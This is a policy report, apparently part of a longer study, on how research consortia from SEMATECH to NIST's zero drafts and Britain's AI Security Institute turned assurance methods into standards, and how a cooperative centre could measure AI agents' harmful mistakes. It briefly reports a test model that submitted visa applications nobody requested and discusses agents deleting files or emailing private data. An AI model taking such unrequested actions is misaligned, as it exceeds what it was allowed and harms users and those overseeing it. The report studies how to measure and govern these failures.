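C_F is the fixed cost, C_V the variable cost and C_Y the cost of wafers lost to faults. TPT is throughput, the number of wafers the machine could process if it never stopped. Y is the share of wafers that come out good, and U is the share of time the machine is in use.

Suppose a machine costs $2 million a year in total and could process 50 wafers an hour, or 438,000 a year. If it runs 80% of the time and 95% of its wafers are good, it produces about 333,000 good wafers at $6.01 each. If breakdowns cut its running time to 60% and the total cost stays the same, each good wafer costs $8.01. A buyer could reasonably pay much more for the reliable machine.

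Wright Williams & Kelly, which sells software for this calculation, dates the start of SEMATECH's model to 1990. SEMI's standard for it, E35, followed in 1995. SEMATECH and Wright Williams & Kelly worked together on a commercial version of the model that uses SEMI's definitions. SEMI was still maintaining the standard when it published a later edition (SEMI, 2018), more than 20 years after the first and three years after SEMATECH lost its independence.

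This is strong evidence that SEMATECH's work led to the standard, but it does not show how much of SEMATECH's wording SEMI used. There is better evidence that the standard is used. Wouters and Sandholzer interviewed many of the industry's experts on cost of ownership and examined documents and software. They describe the standard as voluntary, publicly available and widely used, and cite an earlier study which suggested that no other industry had a comparable one. They also cite research on how chip makers used cost-of-ownership calculations to compare two ways of printing finer circuits, a choice that affected very large investments.

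The standard was popular partly because companies could adapt it. It defines each type of cost, prevents double counting and supplies default values, but a company can replace those values with its own confidential figures or use only part of the method. Two competitors could therefore agree on how to calculate the cost of a wafer without telling each other what they paid for labour.

AI developers could do something similar with assurance methods, for instance by agreeing on how to calculate a failure rate while keeping their test images secret. That would be enough for a company comparing suppliers in private, but a regulator would also need to see the images, because a developer could get a misleadingly low failure rate by choosing easy ones.

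### Reliability measures and wafer size

SEMATECH did not invent the semiconductor industry's main reliability standard, E10, which SEMI published a year before the consortium existed. E10 sorts a machine's time into six basic states and defines measures of how often the machine fails and how quickly engineers can repair it. Pomorski writes in *Major Revision Update for SEMI E10* that it is one of the most widely used SEMI standards, and that suppliers and customers use it to set performance requirements when they negotiate purchases. Few AI assurance methods have yet been shown to be used in individual contracts in this way.

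The cost formula takes its utilisation figure from E10, and the 1996 revision removed inconsistencies between E10 and the new cost standard. SEMATECH's cost model therefore benefited from an earlier agreement on when a machine counted as "down". AI assurance often lacks that kind of agreement, so two laboratories that report how often a chatbot gives harmful answers may be counting different things.

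SEMATECH's international successor was more directly involved in a standard for collecting data from equipment. Semiconductor Digest credits it with leading the effort to complete the text, and reports that volunteers from suppliers and chip makers spent more than 1,700 hours (about one person's working year) on the standard.

The move to 300-millimetre wafers mostly required coordination. A 300-millimetre wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 200-millimetre one, so it holds more chips, but a factory needs new machines to process it. Volume production began in about 2001, six years after SEMATECH started its joint project with foreign chip makers. 300-millimetre wafers then became the usual size for making advanced chips. Equipment makers had an incentive to follow the consortium's timetable because its members were their customers.

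In the National Research Council's *Securing the Future* (2003), Gordon Moore says suppliers criticised the chip industry consortium SEMATECH for starting too early. They had followed its lead and invested in 300-millimetre equipment before chip makers were willing to buy it. An AI assurance centre could make the same mistake by persuading small testing companies to invest in a method before any regulator or buyer has agreed to accept the results.

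### The Australian code and DARPA's monitors

The Australian code for uncrewed vessels came out four years after the centre's federal grant began. The code's best-documented user is the company behind the small prototype EMAPS, which used it to prepare an application. An exemption that listed the code among the reasons for approval would be much stronger evidence that the code is in use.

Horne and colleagues say the code made it easier to apply, which is useful evidence, although Horne had led the work that produced the code. The documented use of the centre's method for ethical AI extends less far, because its best-documented users, the developers of Athena AI, were working on one of the centre's own projects.

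The clearest link between DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme and aviation standards is the programme's use of an existing standard. ASTM International, an American standards body, published F3269, a standard on run-time assurance for drones, in 2017, the year before DARPA's contractors started work. Collins Aerospace used an architecture from F3269 when it demonstrated its monitors on Boeing's taxiing platform. ASTM widened the standard in 2021 to cover other aircraft, but it is unclear whether DARPA's programme influenced the new edition.

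The demonstration was still valuable because it tried a published standard on a type of component that is especially hard to assure. A committee can learn from such a trial without citing it. But DARPA cannot count the standard itself as a result of the programme.

A link to aviation's draft standard for machine learning, ED-324, is harder to establish. Its committee worked on many of the same problems at the same time as DARPA's contractors. The draft leaves out models that keep learning in service, but the programme's monitors could still be relevant, because a model that never changes can encounter unfamiliar conditions. A reference in the draft to one of the programme's papers, or a comment from the committee explaining where a requirement came from, would settle whether the research had any effect.

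### Fraunhofer and Confiance.ai

Fraunhofer IAIS's assessment catalogue has gone further towards becoming a standard, because MISSION KI's voluntary minimum standard builds on it. However, the institute took part in MISSION KI, so it was partly adopting its own work.

MISSION KI and the Australian centre are not standards bodies, so a document they call a standard may not have gone through the consensus process of DIN or ISO.

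Fraunhofer IAIS worked with DIN on the Certified AI project, which gave its researchers a direct route into German and international standards committees. This makes the institute's claim to have influenced international standards more plausible, but its press release did not name a standard or a clause. Readers could check the claim by looking for the catalogue in the bibliographies of ISO's AI standards, or by comparing the catalogue's five risk areas for reliability with the text of those standards.

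Confiance.ai had less time because it released its method and tools only in March 2024. IRT SystemX says the association that now looks after the tools helps companies comply with regulation, but that does not show that a standards committee or regulator has accepted any of the tools. The companies in the published trials were all founding members of the programme.

Both bodies also depend on a timetable they do not control. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards to support the AI Act by April 2025, and they missed that deadline. Once the Commission formally recognises such a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements, so a single clause taken from the French or German work would matter more than thousands of downloads.

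### NIST's zero drafts

NIST created its zero drafts to turn research into published standards faster. The usual process starts with a short proposal, and a committee may spend years negotiating the text. NIST wants to give the committee a nearly complete document that already reflects comments from people who don't normally attend standards meetings. It announced the project in March 2025, offered four topics and chose two: AI testing and evaluation (TEVV) and the documentation of datasets and models.

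For each topic, NIST publishes an outline, collects comments, writes a full draft, revises it and submits the result to a standards body. It had released its TEVV outline by summer 2025, and its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025) followed in September.

The documentation draft moved faster than the one on TEVV, which was still at the outline stage on NIST's list at the end of July 2026. That month, NIST published the first full version of the documentation draft, Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*. It lists the facts that a developer should or could publish about a model or dataset. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026) describes it as the first document of its kind from the project. NIST accepted comments until 16 September and said that the next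 revision might be the last, but it does not appear to have published that revision.

The AI Consortium is one of several sources of advice to NIST on its zero drafts. NIST also takes comments from a working group of federal agencies, from listening sessions hosted by outside organisations, and from anyone who sends an email. So even if a zero draft becomes an ISO standard, it will be hard to tell how much the consortium contributed. Publishing the consortium's comments separately would make its contribution easier to identify.

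NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) sets out the route for the TEVV draft. NIST will submit it to INCITS/AI, which may propose it to SC 42 as a new project. If SC 42 agrees, its members can change any part of the text. NIST expects to have no more influence at that stage than any other contributor to a national committee, and does not plan to maintain the document. ISO estimates that a standard usually takes about three years from first proposal to publication. At that pace, a text that NIST submitted in early 2027 would be published as a standard in 2030, although a thorough draft might save some time.

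The TEVV draft will define terms, explain which kinds of evaluation suit which objectives, and help organisations turn broad aims into something they can check. It will not prescribe particular tests, because NIST considers the field to be changing too fast. NIST also points out that developers cannot generally prove a large model correct, that many results will be probabilities, and that a result may stop being valid when the model or its surroundings change.

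In its March 2026 slides, NIST listed methods and metrics for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) among the topics that urgently need standards and are ready for them. It said conformity assessment and test datasets need more scientific work, and explainability needs foundational research. The TEVV draft would supply a common framework without the detailed methods, so a developer could follow it carefully and still choose a weak test.

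NIST's framework for managing AI risks shows that the agency's guidance can enter standards. According to the slides, several standards either cite it explicitly or have had its contents mapped onto them by NIST. But NIST published the framework in January 2023, before the consortium existed.

### Britain's AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium

Britain is concentrating on the people who carry out assurance. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set out its policy in the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025). According to techUK's *One year on* (2026), the department planned to convene a consortium, develop a skills framework, map good practice on access to information and launch an innovation fund. The AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium followed in June 2026.

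BCS, the professional body for people who work in computing, leads the consortium, and Emma McGuigan chairs it. The other founding members include the British Standards Institution, the national accreditation service, the National Physical Laboratory, the Chartered Quality Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society. The trade association techUK runs an industry advisory group. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists what five working groups should deliver in the first year:

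- a framework of the skills and knowledge that an assurance practitioner needs
- a voluntary code of ethics, with a process for registering people who follow it
- requirements for the information that assessors should receive
- recommendations on data standards and on making British qualifications work abroad
- recommendations on how the profession should grow, including whether it should use certification or registration.

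The consortium is therefore not a research centre, and none of these outputs is a new test for an AI system. It could still help address two common reasons standards go unused: a shortage of qualified assessors and their lack of access to the systems they assess. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) expects the work to lead to professional certification, probably starting with AI auditors.

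Registration would show that an auditor had certain skills and had agreed to certain rules, but not whether the auditor's methods work. Two qualified auditors could disagree about a chatbot because the field has no accepted test for the harm they are assessing. Britain's new auditing profession will need methods from elsewhere, such as the National Physical Laboratory or international standards.

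The consortium also has an economic purpose. The government estimates that the British AI assurance market was worth about £1 billion in 2024 and could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if AI adoption meets fewer barriers, which would require growth of about 30% a year for 11 years. Several members would gain from a larger market because they sell standards, accreditation or professional membership. It makes sense to include them because they know how to run a profession, but the code of ethics will need strong rules on independence.

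The first-year outputs should be ready by about June 2027. The consortium does not appear to have published any yet. The Starmer government, which published the roadmap, ended in 2026, so the consortium's progress will depend partly on whether the next government keeps the policy.

### How far each case got

The years in the table run from the start of the work to the stage shown, except where it says otherwise.

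| Output | Furthest documented stage | Years taken | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEMATECH's cost-of-ownership model | Widely used standard | 5 to publication (1990–1995) | Publication dates and Wouters and Sandholzer's field study; the amount of shared text is unclear |
| E10 reliability measures, which SEMATECH supported | Recorded use in purchase negotiations | Not applicable, since E10 dates from 1986 | Pomorski's account; SEMATECH's arm supplied software |
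| 300-millimetre wafers | Industry-wide use | About 6 (1995–2001) | Moore's account of SEMATECH's coordination |
| Australian vessel code | Published code, which one owner used to prepare an application | 4 to publication (2018–2022) | The owner's case study |
| Australian method for ethical AI | Tested method | 3 (2019–2022) | An account by people with ties to the project |
| DARPA's monitors and verification tools | Tested method | 2 (2018–2020) | DARPA's account of vehicle tests |
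| Fraunhofer IAIS's catalogue | Basis of a voluntary German standard | 2 to the catalogue's publication (2019–2021) | MISSION KI's standard, which the institute helped to write |
| Confiance.ai's method and tools | Tested method | 3 (2021–2024) | Trials by founding members |
| NIST's documentation zero draft | Full draft | 1.3 (March 2025–July 2026) | The published draft |
| NIST's TEVV zero draft | Outline | Less than 1 (2025) | The published outline |
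| British stakeholder consortium | Work under way | Began in June 2026 | BCS's list of planned outputs |

The comparison slightly favours SEMATECH, because its results have had more than 30 years to spread and researchers have had that long to study them. Confiance.ai ended only two years ago. SEMATECH's model was published five years after work on it began, so it would be too early to call a three-year-old method a failure because no standard cites it.

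The AI work is also harder to trace. A company does not have to disclose which method its managers relied on when they decided to use a system, and regulators keep much of the evidence in product approvals confidential. Some of these methods may have more users than the table shows.

### What the successes have in common

The chip makers paying for the development of SEMATECH's cost model also needed it, because it gave them a better way to choose between expensive machines. They could start using it immediately, without waiting for a regulator, and suppliers then had to learn it to win orders. The vessel code also had a known audience, though a much smaller one. Confiance.ai's members needed its tools for their own products but could not make a certification body accept the results.

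SEMATECH could also send its work to SEMI, which already ran equipment standards committees that included suppliers and customers, and had published E10 before the cost model existed. Fraunhofer IAIS improved the chances of its work becoming a standard by bringing in DIN at the project stage. A centre that waits until its last year to contact a standards body may find that the body has no work planned on its subject, and the researchers who could answer the committee's questions will soon leave.

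Maintenance also mattered. SEMI revised both standards repeatedly, and other organisations supplied training and software. SEMATECH did not have to fund this work indefinitely, because companies used the standards often enough to send volunteers and buy tools. A government could reasonably ask any new assurance centre who will answer questions about its method five years after the grant ends.

The successful standards also dealt with an easier problem, because they measured suppliers' machines and did not expose the members' own failures.

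### Can standards keep up with new models?

SEMATECH's cost model took five years to become a standard. A developer that releases a major model every six months would release ten in that time. A standard about the particular weaknesses of today's chatbots could therefore be obsolete before the final vote. NIST lists "trailing the technology" as one way AI standards differ from many others.

The delay matters much less for aircraft. A manufacturer may spend years developing a model and then keep it in service unchanged, and ED-324 covers this kind of system. Regulators also want a long record of evidence before they change their rules. An approved method that arrives in 2027 can be useful to an aircraft maker for decades.

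When models change quickly, standards bodies can standardise the parts of a test method that are likely to last. E35 fixes the formula for cost of ownership and lets users change the figures. A standard for chatbot testing could similarly fix how testers choose a sample, who marks the answers, how testers report uncertainty and what they must disclose. A testing laboratory would replace the questions every few months.

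The weakness of this arrangement is that it leaves the laboratory to decide much of what the standard would otherwise specify. If the new questions are easier than the old ones, a model can appear to have improved when only the test has changed. Running some old questions alongside the new ones for a while would help detect this, as would having a second laboratory repeat part of the work.

Test results also need to expire. If a developer changes a model every month, a buyer needs to know which version passed and which changes require a new test. A standard could require testing after any retraining, but this would be expensive for a small fix and might discourage developers from making it. It could instead require a short set of checks after every change, and a full assessment if any check gives an unexpected result. Someone other than the developer should help decide what counts as unexpected.

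Going faster also has drawbacks, because voting and public comment give outsiders time to find mistakes, and a regulator has more reason to trust a method that has passed both. A committee that standardised the most popular test each year might keep up with new models but give official status to tests that measure very little. Governments can reduce the delay without skipping this scrutiny by asking for guidance first, trying it on real products and turning only the parts that work into a formal standard. Australia's vessel code and NIST's zero drafts both allow for this, if somebody records what happens when people use them.

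## When is a cooperative centre better than the alternatives?

Someone has to develop a test for AI agents before a standards body can adopt it. A cooperative centre could do this work, but so could a government institute, a contract programme, a university centre with charity funding or an industry body. The choice affects which systems the researchers can examine and whether the public learns the results.

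### Counting an agent's harmful mistakes

Suppose companies and their customers want a shared way to estimate how often an AI agent does something harmful that nobody asked for, such as deleting the wrong files or emailing private data to a stranger. Governments already face such cases. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the first case before a new White House task force on AI concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) lists measuring agents' behaviour among the problems where research lags behind deployment.

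The developer first has to define a harmful action and collect records of tasks that the agent has completed. Nobody can read a million records, so a program screens them for signs of trouble and people check samples. With invented figures, the calculation might go like this:

- The program flags 10,000 of one million tasks. Reviewers check 1,000 of those and find 80 harmful mistakes, which suggests about 800 among all the flagged tasks.
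- The other 990,000 tasks look harmless. Reviewers check 3,000 of them and find no mistakes. They can be 95% confident that the rate among these tasks is below about one in 1,000, which still allows up to 990 mistakes.

The agent may therefore have made about 800 harmful mistakes or nearly 1,800. Most of the uncertainty comes from the tasks that looked harmless.

A tester could run the agent in a simulated office instead, but the result would depend on how closely the simulation resembled customers' work. The best evidence is in the companies' own usage records, which are also the records most likely to embarrass them.

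| Arrangement | Who supplies agents and records | Who pays | Who sees each company's results | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Companies that agree to | Taxpayers | Institute staff, the developer and perhaps other officials | The institute, if the government lets it |
| Contract programme | Contractors, or researchers using models that anyone can download | Taxpayers | The agency and its contractors | Usually the contractors |
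| University centre with charity funding | Partner companies, or researchers using downloadable models | The charity and the university | The researchers and the partner concerned | The researchers, within their agreement with the partner |
| Industry body | Members | Members | Members, or an auditor they hire | The body, if its members agree |
| Cooperative centre | Members | Government and members | The centre's staff, and each company for its own agent | The centre, if its founding agreement gives it that right |

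### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government set up its AI Security Institute in November 2023 to test the most advanced models, often before release. The institute's initial funding was £100 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities and hiring excellent technical staff, although it pays less than companies do.

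The institute cannot compel a company to show it anything. In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked AI companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. Such a delay matters because companies release models quickly. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised companies to allow for up to 30 days of US government access before a release. If US agencies used all 30 days and the company released the model the next day, British testers who had to wait would have no time to test it before release.

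Because taxpayers fund the institute, companies can't respond to an unwelcome report by cutting off its money, but they could still stop cooperating. Parliament could give the institute a legal right to test models, although that right would be hard to enforce against an American company that had not yet released its model in Britain.

The institute is well placed to spread a test once it has one, because it publishes Inspect, free software for running evaluations that several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use. If the institute wrote its agent test in Inspect, these organisations could run it almost immediately. Someone would still have to decide what counts as a harmful action, and an institute that mostly sees models before release would have to rely on simulated tasks.

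Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to go further and help set requirements for British assurance firms, which the national accreditation service could then certify. This would give the institute's methods a route into government purchasing. It would also require a political decision to widen the institute's remit, and would take up time that the same specialists need for testing.

### Contract programmes and downloadable models

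A government agency that pays contractors can start quickly and choose work that no company would have proposed. HRL's contract under Assured Autonomy began nine months after DARPA announced the programme. The agency can also require that one organisation supply a system and a different one test it, as DARPA did.

Access would be harder to arrange for AI agents than it was for vehicles. Boeing and Northrop Grumman are used to working for the Defense Department, but a company that earns billions from AI subscriptions has little reason to open its customer records for a contract worth a few million dollars.

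Contractors can start without a company's permission by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They could compare definitions of harm, try several screening programs and measure how often reviewers disagree. They would still not know whether a rate measured in a simulated office predicted mistakes in real offices.

Kraprayoon recommends small, fast grants for early research of this kind, and cites an older US scheme in which more than 10% of projects led to "transformative research results". That is a good return for small grants, although what counts as "transformative" is a matter of judgement.

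For work with clear technical milestones, Kraprayoon also suggests advance market commitments, in which a government promises, before a product exists, to buy it if it meets agreed terms. A purchasing promise could also help agent testing. If a government department said it would buy only agents with a measured error rate from a certain date onwards, developers would want a method that the department accepted. DARPA's tools had no such customer waiting for them.

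### York's Assuring Autonomy programme

The University of York worked on many of the same problems as DARPA's contractors, but with much less money. Its programme ran from 2018 to 2023 on £12 million from the university and Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity, according to York's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme*. The foundation owns Lloyd's Register, a business that inspects ships and sells safety services, so it could gain if demand for assurance grows. However, neither funder makes autonomous vehicles, so they had no product to protect.

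In 2021 Richard Hawkins and colleagues at York published the programme's method for machine-learning components, known as AMLAS. It has six stages, which could apply to a camera system that helps an uncrewed boat avoid kayaks (the figures are invented):

1. **Scope the work.** Engineers start from a hazard of the whole boat, such as hitting a kayak, and decide what the camera system must do to prevent it and in which waters.
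2. **Set requirements for the learned component.** It might have to detect 99.9% of kayaks within 200 metres in daylight, and keep working when there is spray on the lens.
3. **Manage the data.** The team explains why its images suit those requirements, and sets aside some that the developers never see.
4. **Train the model.** The developers record their choices and test the model as they go.
5. **Verify the model.** Other people test it on the hidden images, and use mathematical proof where they can.
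6. **Deploy it.** Engineers install the model on the boat, check that it still meets its requirements there and plan how to detect conditions for which nobody prepared it.

Each stage produces an argument with evidence, and together these form the component's part of the boat's assurance case. AMLAS partly replaces traceability. Engineers cannot trace a network's internal settings to a function, but they can trace each requirement to a hazard and each set of images to a requirement. They still have to decide whether 99.9% is enough. Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for models trained in advance on labelled examples, so it doesn't easily fit an AI agent that chooses its own steps in many kinds of task.

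York tested its ideas in 26 demonstration projects in fields including shipping, space and healthcare. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA) publishes Demonstrator Project Review* lists a total investment of more than £5.5 million, an average of about £210,000 per project. York also reports 169 peer-reviewed papers, more than 1,000 people trained, and contributions to 14 research, regulatory and standards publications.

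These figures show that the programme was productive and that regulators knew about it. They are weaker evidence of adoption, because a contribution could be anything from a comment on a draft to a whole chapter. York's own centre wrote the review of the demonstration projects, and neither the centre's summary nor the foundation's identifies a product that a regulator approved on the basis of AMLAS.

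Funding continued after the first programme ended. The university's web page *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* dates its successor's launch to April 2024, and Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* describes the successor as a £10 million partnership. York could therefore keep specialists who knew the first programme's guidance. Neither the Australian centre nor Confiance.ai had arranged this as securely. A charity doesn't have to ask a legislature for money every year, although it too can change its priorities.

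York would be a good place to write the first version of an agent test. Its researchers have experience connecting measurements to safety claims, and they could publish a method even if it made every company look bad. But they would need a company's permission to see customer records, and the agreement granting it could restrict what they published.

### The Frontier Model Forum and the White House Accord

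AI companies can also do the work themselves. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It publishes guidance on testing and managing risk. Its founders and philanthropists created a fund of more than $10 million for safety research by outside researchers. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had agreed to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities.

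An industry body has the best access, because its members already own the agents and the records. It can also move fast, because it doesn't have to wait for a legislature or a grant. But its members decide whether anyone else sees what they share. If they keep it private, sharing may help them fix a fault, but it won't help a hospital choose between two agents.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence gives industry a larger role. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a one-page pact that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. President Trump called it "morally binding". It provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that boards would independently review the auditors' reports and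 that the agreement was only a start (IANS, *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence*, 2026).

The companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Auditors may therefore start before they have standards to audit against. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that a proposed federal framework relied on evaluation methods and certified assessors that did not yet exist and would take years to develop. The first audits can check whether a company follows its own procedures, but they can't compare two companies' agents by a common measure.

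The accord also encourages the companies to meet regularly and set safety standards. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, expects this to lead to a self-regulatory organisation, through which companies write rules for their own industry (*Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Council on Foreign Relations). The usual model is FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. In July the administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet models with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The White House's AI task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting in October.

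FINRA differs from the expected AI body in important ways. Nguyen points out that it has thousands of members and a board with directors who represent the public, so a few firms would struggle to control it. American law also requires most stockbrokers to join, and a federal regulator oversees FINRA. An AI body would start with six members that could leave at any time. Steele (2026), in a Roosevelt Institute article on financial crises and AI self-regulation, concludes that such bodies can play a limited role but can't replace public oversight.

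Nguyen also expects companies left to themselves to measure only whether AI can develop itself, how dangerous its cyber, biological and chemical skills are, and how well people can control it. These measurements might miss an agent that emails a patient's records to the wrong address. Nguyen suggests adding banks, healthcare companies, government laboratories and public-interest groups as a second class of members, who could object in public if the companies ignored their advice. A national laboratory would help choose what to measure. With those changes and some public money, the body would be close to a cooperative research centre.

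### Where a cooperative centre has the advantage

The strongest reason to set up a cooperative centre is that several companies hold evidence that is much more useful when combined. In the agent example, one company checked 3,000 tasks that looked harmless and could not rule out 990 hidden mistakes in a million tasks. If six companies used the same screening program and each checked 3,000 tasks, the centre would have results for 18,000. If none of those tasks contained a mistake, the centre could put the rate of hidden mistakes below about one in 6,000, or at most 165 mistakes.

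This calculation works for each company only if the program misses mistakes about equally often in all six companies' records. The centre would have to check this, because a program that works well on coding tasks may work badly on medical ones. Finding such a difference would be useful, and no company could find it alone.

A government institute or an industry body could do the same calculation if it had the records. A cooperative centre is more likely than an institute to get them, because companies help design the method and can insist on rules for handling their data. It is also more likely than an industry body to publish, as long as the government makes publication a condition of its funding. Both advantages depend on the founding agreement. NIST's consortium has most of the right members, but it pays nobody to do the work and tightly limits what members can say about it.

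A cooperative centre is a poor choice if no regulator or large buyer intends to use the method it would develop. Companies then have little reason to risk exposing their mistakes, and a university could develop a basic version for much less money. A government institute is better suited to testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon, since few people should see those tests. For urgent warnings about attacks, an industry body is better because it can pass them on before a centre has finished negotiating its membership agreement.

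A cooperative centre takes time to set up. SEMATECH took about two years to find out that its original plan was wrong. A new centre could not help the auditors AI companies are hiring this winter, but it could supply a better audit method a few years later.

Companies that help develop a test should not also decide whether their products pass it. A centre could develop and maintain the method and leave the testing to independent evaluators or a government institute. The evaluators would report any problems with the method.

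### Current proposals

The Federation of American Scientists' plan would expand the US government's AI testing centre to 80–150 technical staff. It would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run, compared with the present budget of $10 million. The running cost is roughly $0.8–1 million a year for each technical employee, including computing and support. York's programme cost an average of £2 million a year, so even the lower estimate of the running cost would pay for more than 20 programmes of that size.

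Much of the difference comes from security and the kind of testing involved. Some tests require a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and a thief who obtained them could run the model. The plan calls for an isolated facility that could withstand attacks by foreign governments. It would use a modest 128 to 512 AI chips.

The expense is easier to justify for testing dangerous capabilities than for counting everyday mistakes. A secure building would protect a model's weights, but it would not make companies willing to hand over customer records. The plan recommends studying whether existing laws could give the centre more power to obtain models.

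The plan also assumes that a higher rank would make the centre more effective. The director would become the president's principal adviser on AI risks and could contribute to the daily intelligence briefing. That would help urgent warnings reach the right people, but it would tie the centre more closely to the White House, which has already stopped it from publishing. The planned GAO review after three years is a useful safeguard, although it could not restore reports that officials had blocked. The plan aimed for full capacity by early 2027 if work began at once, but in November 2026 the centre still had its old budget.

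Kraprayoon's memo, which the federation also published, proposes something closer to a cooperative centre. DARPA and the National Science Foundation would jointly lead a consortium of government, AI companies and universities. Companies would contribute access to models and computing time. In return, government-funded researchers would work on problems the companies face in deploying AI, and members would get early access to the results. Companies would keep full commercial rights, and the government could use the results for its own purposes.

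The plan relies on companies wanting better assurance so that they can sell to banks, hospitals and other regulated customers. This is a reasonable assumption for an AI agent that handles patients' records, but a weaker one for a consumer chatbot that already has plenty of users. The proposed rights also suit a product better than a test, because a test can become a standard only if rivals outside the consortium and regulators abroad can use it. Kraprayoon mentions a patent pool, which would let companies license all the relevant patents through one agreement, but free publication would be simpler for most assurance methods.

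Kraprayoon thinks agencies could start by moving 5–10% of their existing AI research money to assurance and security, though this would probably be less than the problem requires. Agencies can also easily take this money back, so a consortium that depended on it would need a multi-year commitment before companies could sensibly assign staff.

In The Fulcrum's *A Proven Playbook for AI Leadership*, Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, proposes an AI consortium modelled on SEMATECH, with a narrow purpose, a fixed end date and substantial private money. It would pay for precompetitive research that the market neglects and share the results widely. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), Frazier has separately argued that existing government systems cannot detect the risks of advanced models or judge companies'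 precautions, so using the companies' expertise makes sense.

Companies could raise enough money to fund a large centre. If each of the six that signed the accord paid SEMATECH's old maximum contribution of $15 million, they would raise $90 million a year, which is within the range that the federation estimates for its larger federal centre.

Frazier's account of SEMATECH is more favourable than the record supports. Frazier cites Intel's report that it saved $300 million on contributions of $17 million, and economists' estimate that the investment returned between $1.40 and $2.80, presumably per dollar. Intel's figure is self-reported, and the research on SEMATECH's effects is too uncertain to support a confident estimate of the public return. SEMATECH also delayed outsiders' access to its results at first, so an AI consortium would have to promise wider sharing than SEMATECH initially did.

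The consortium's proposed purpose is also fairly broad. It includes new kinds of AI beyond language models, tests of what models can do, and research to help the United States keep pace with its rivals. Most private members would choose a more capable agent over a better count of its mistakes, so a government that wanted assurance from this consortium would have to reserve part of the budget for that work.

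An end date would put pressure on the researchers to finish and stop the consortium from outliving its usefulness. But a test for AI agents will need new tasks and checks as the agents change. Before the first grant began, the founders would need to find a body to maintain the consortium's methods, as SEMI maintained SEMATECH's cost model, and pay for enough staff there to keep the tests up to date.
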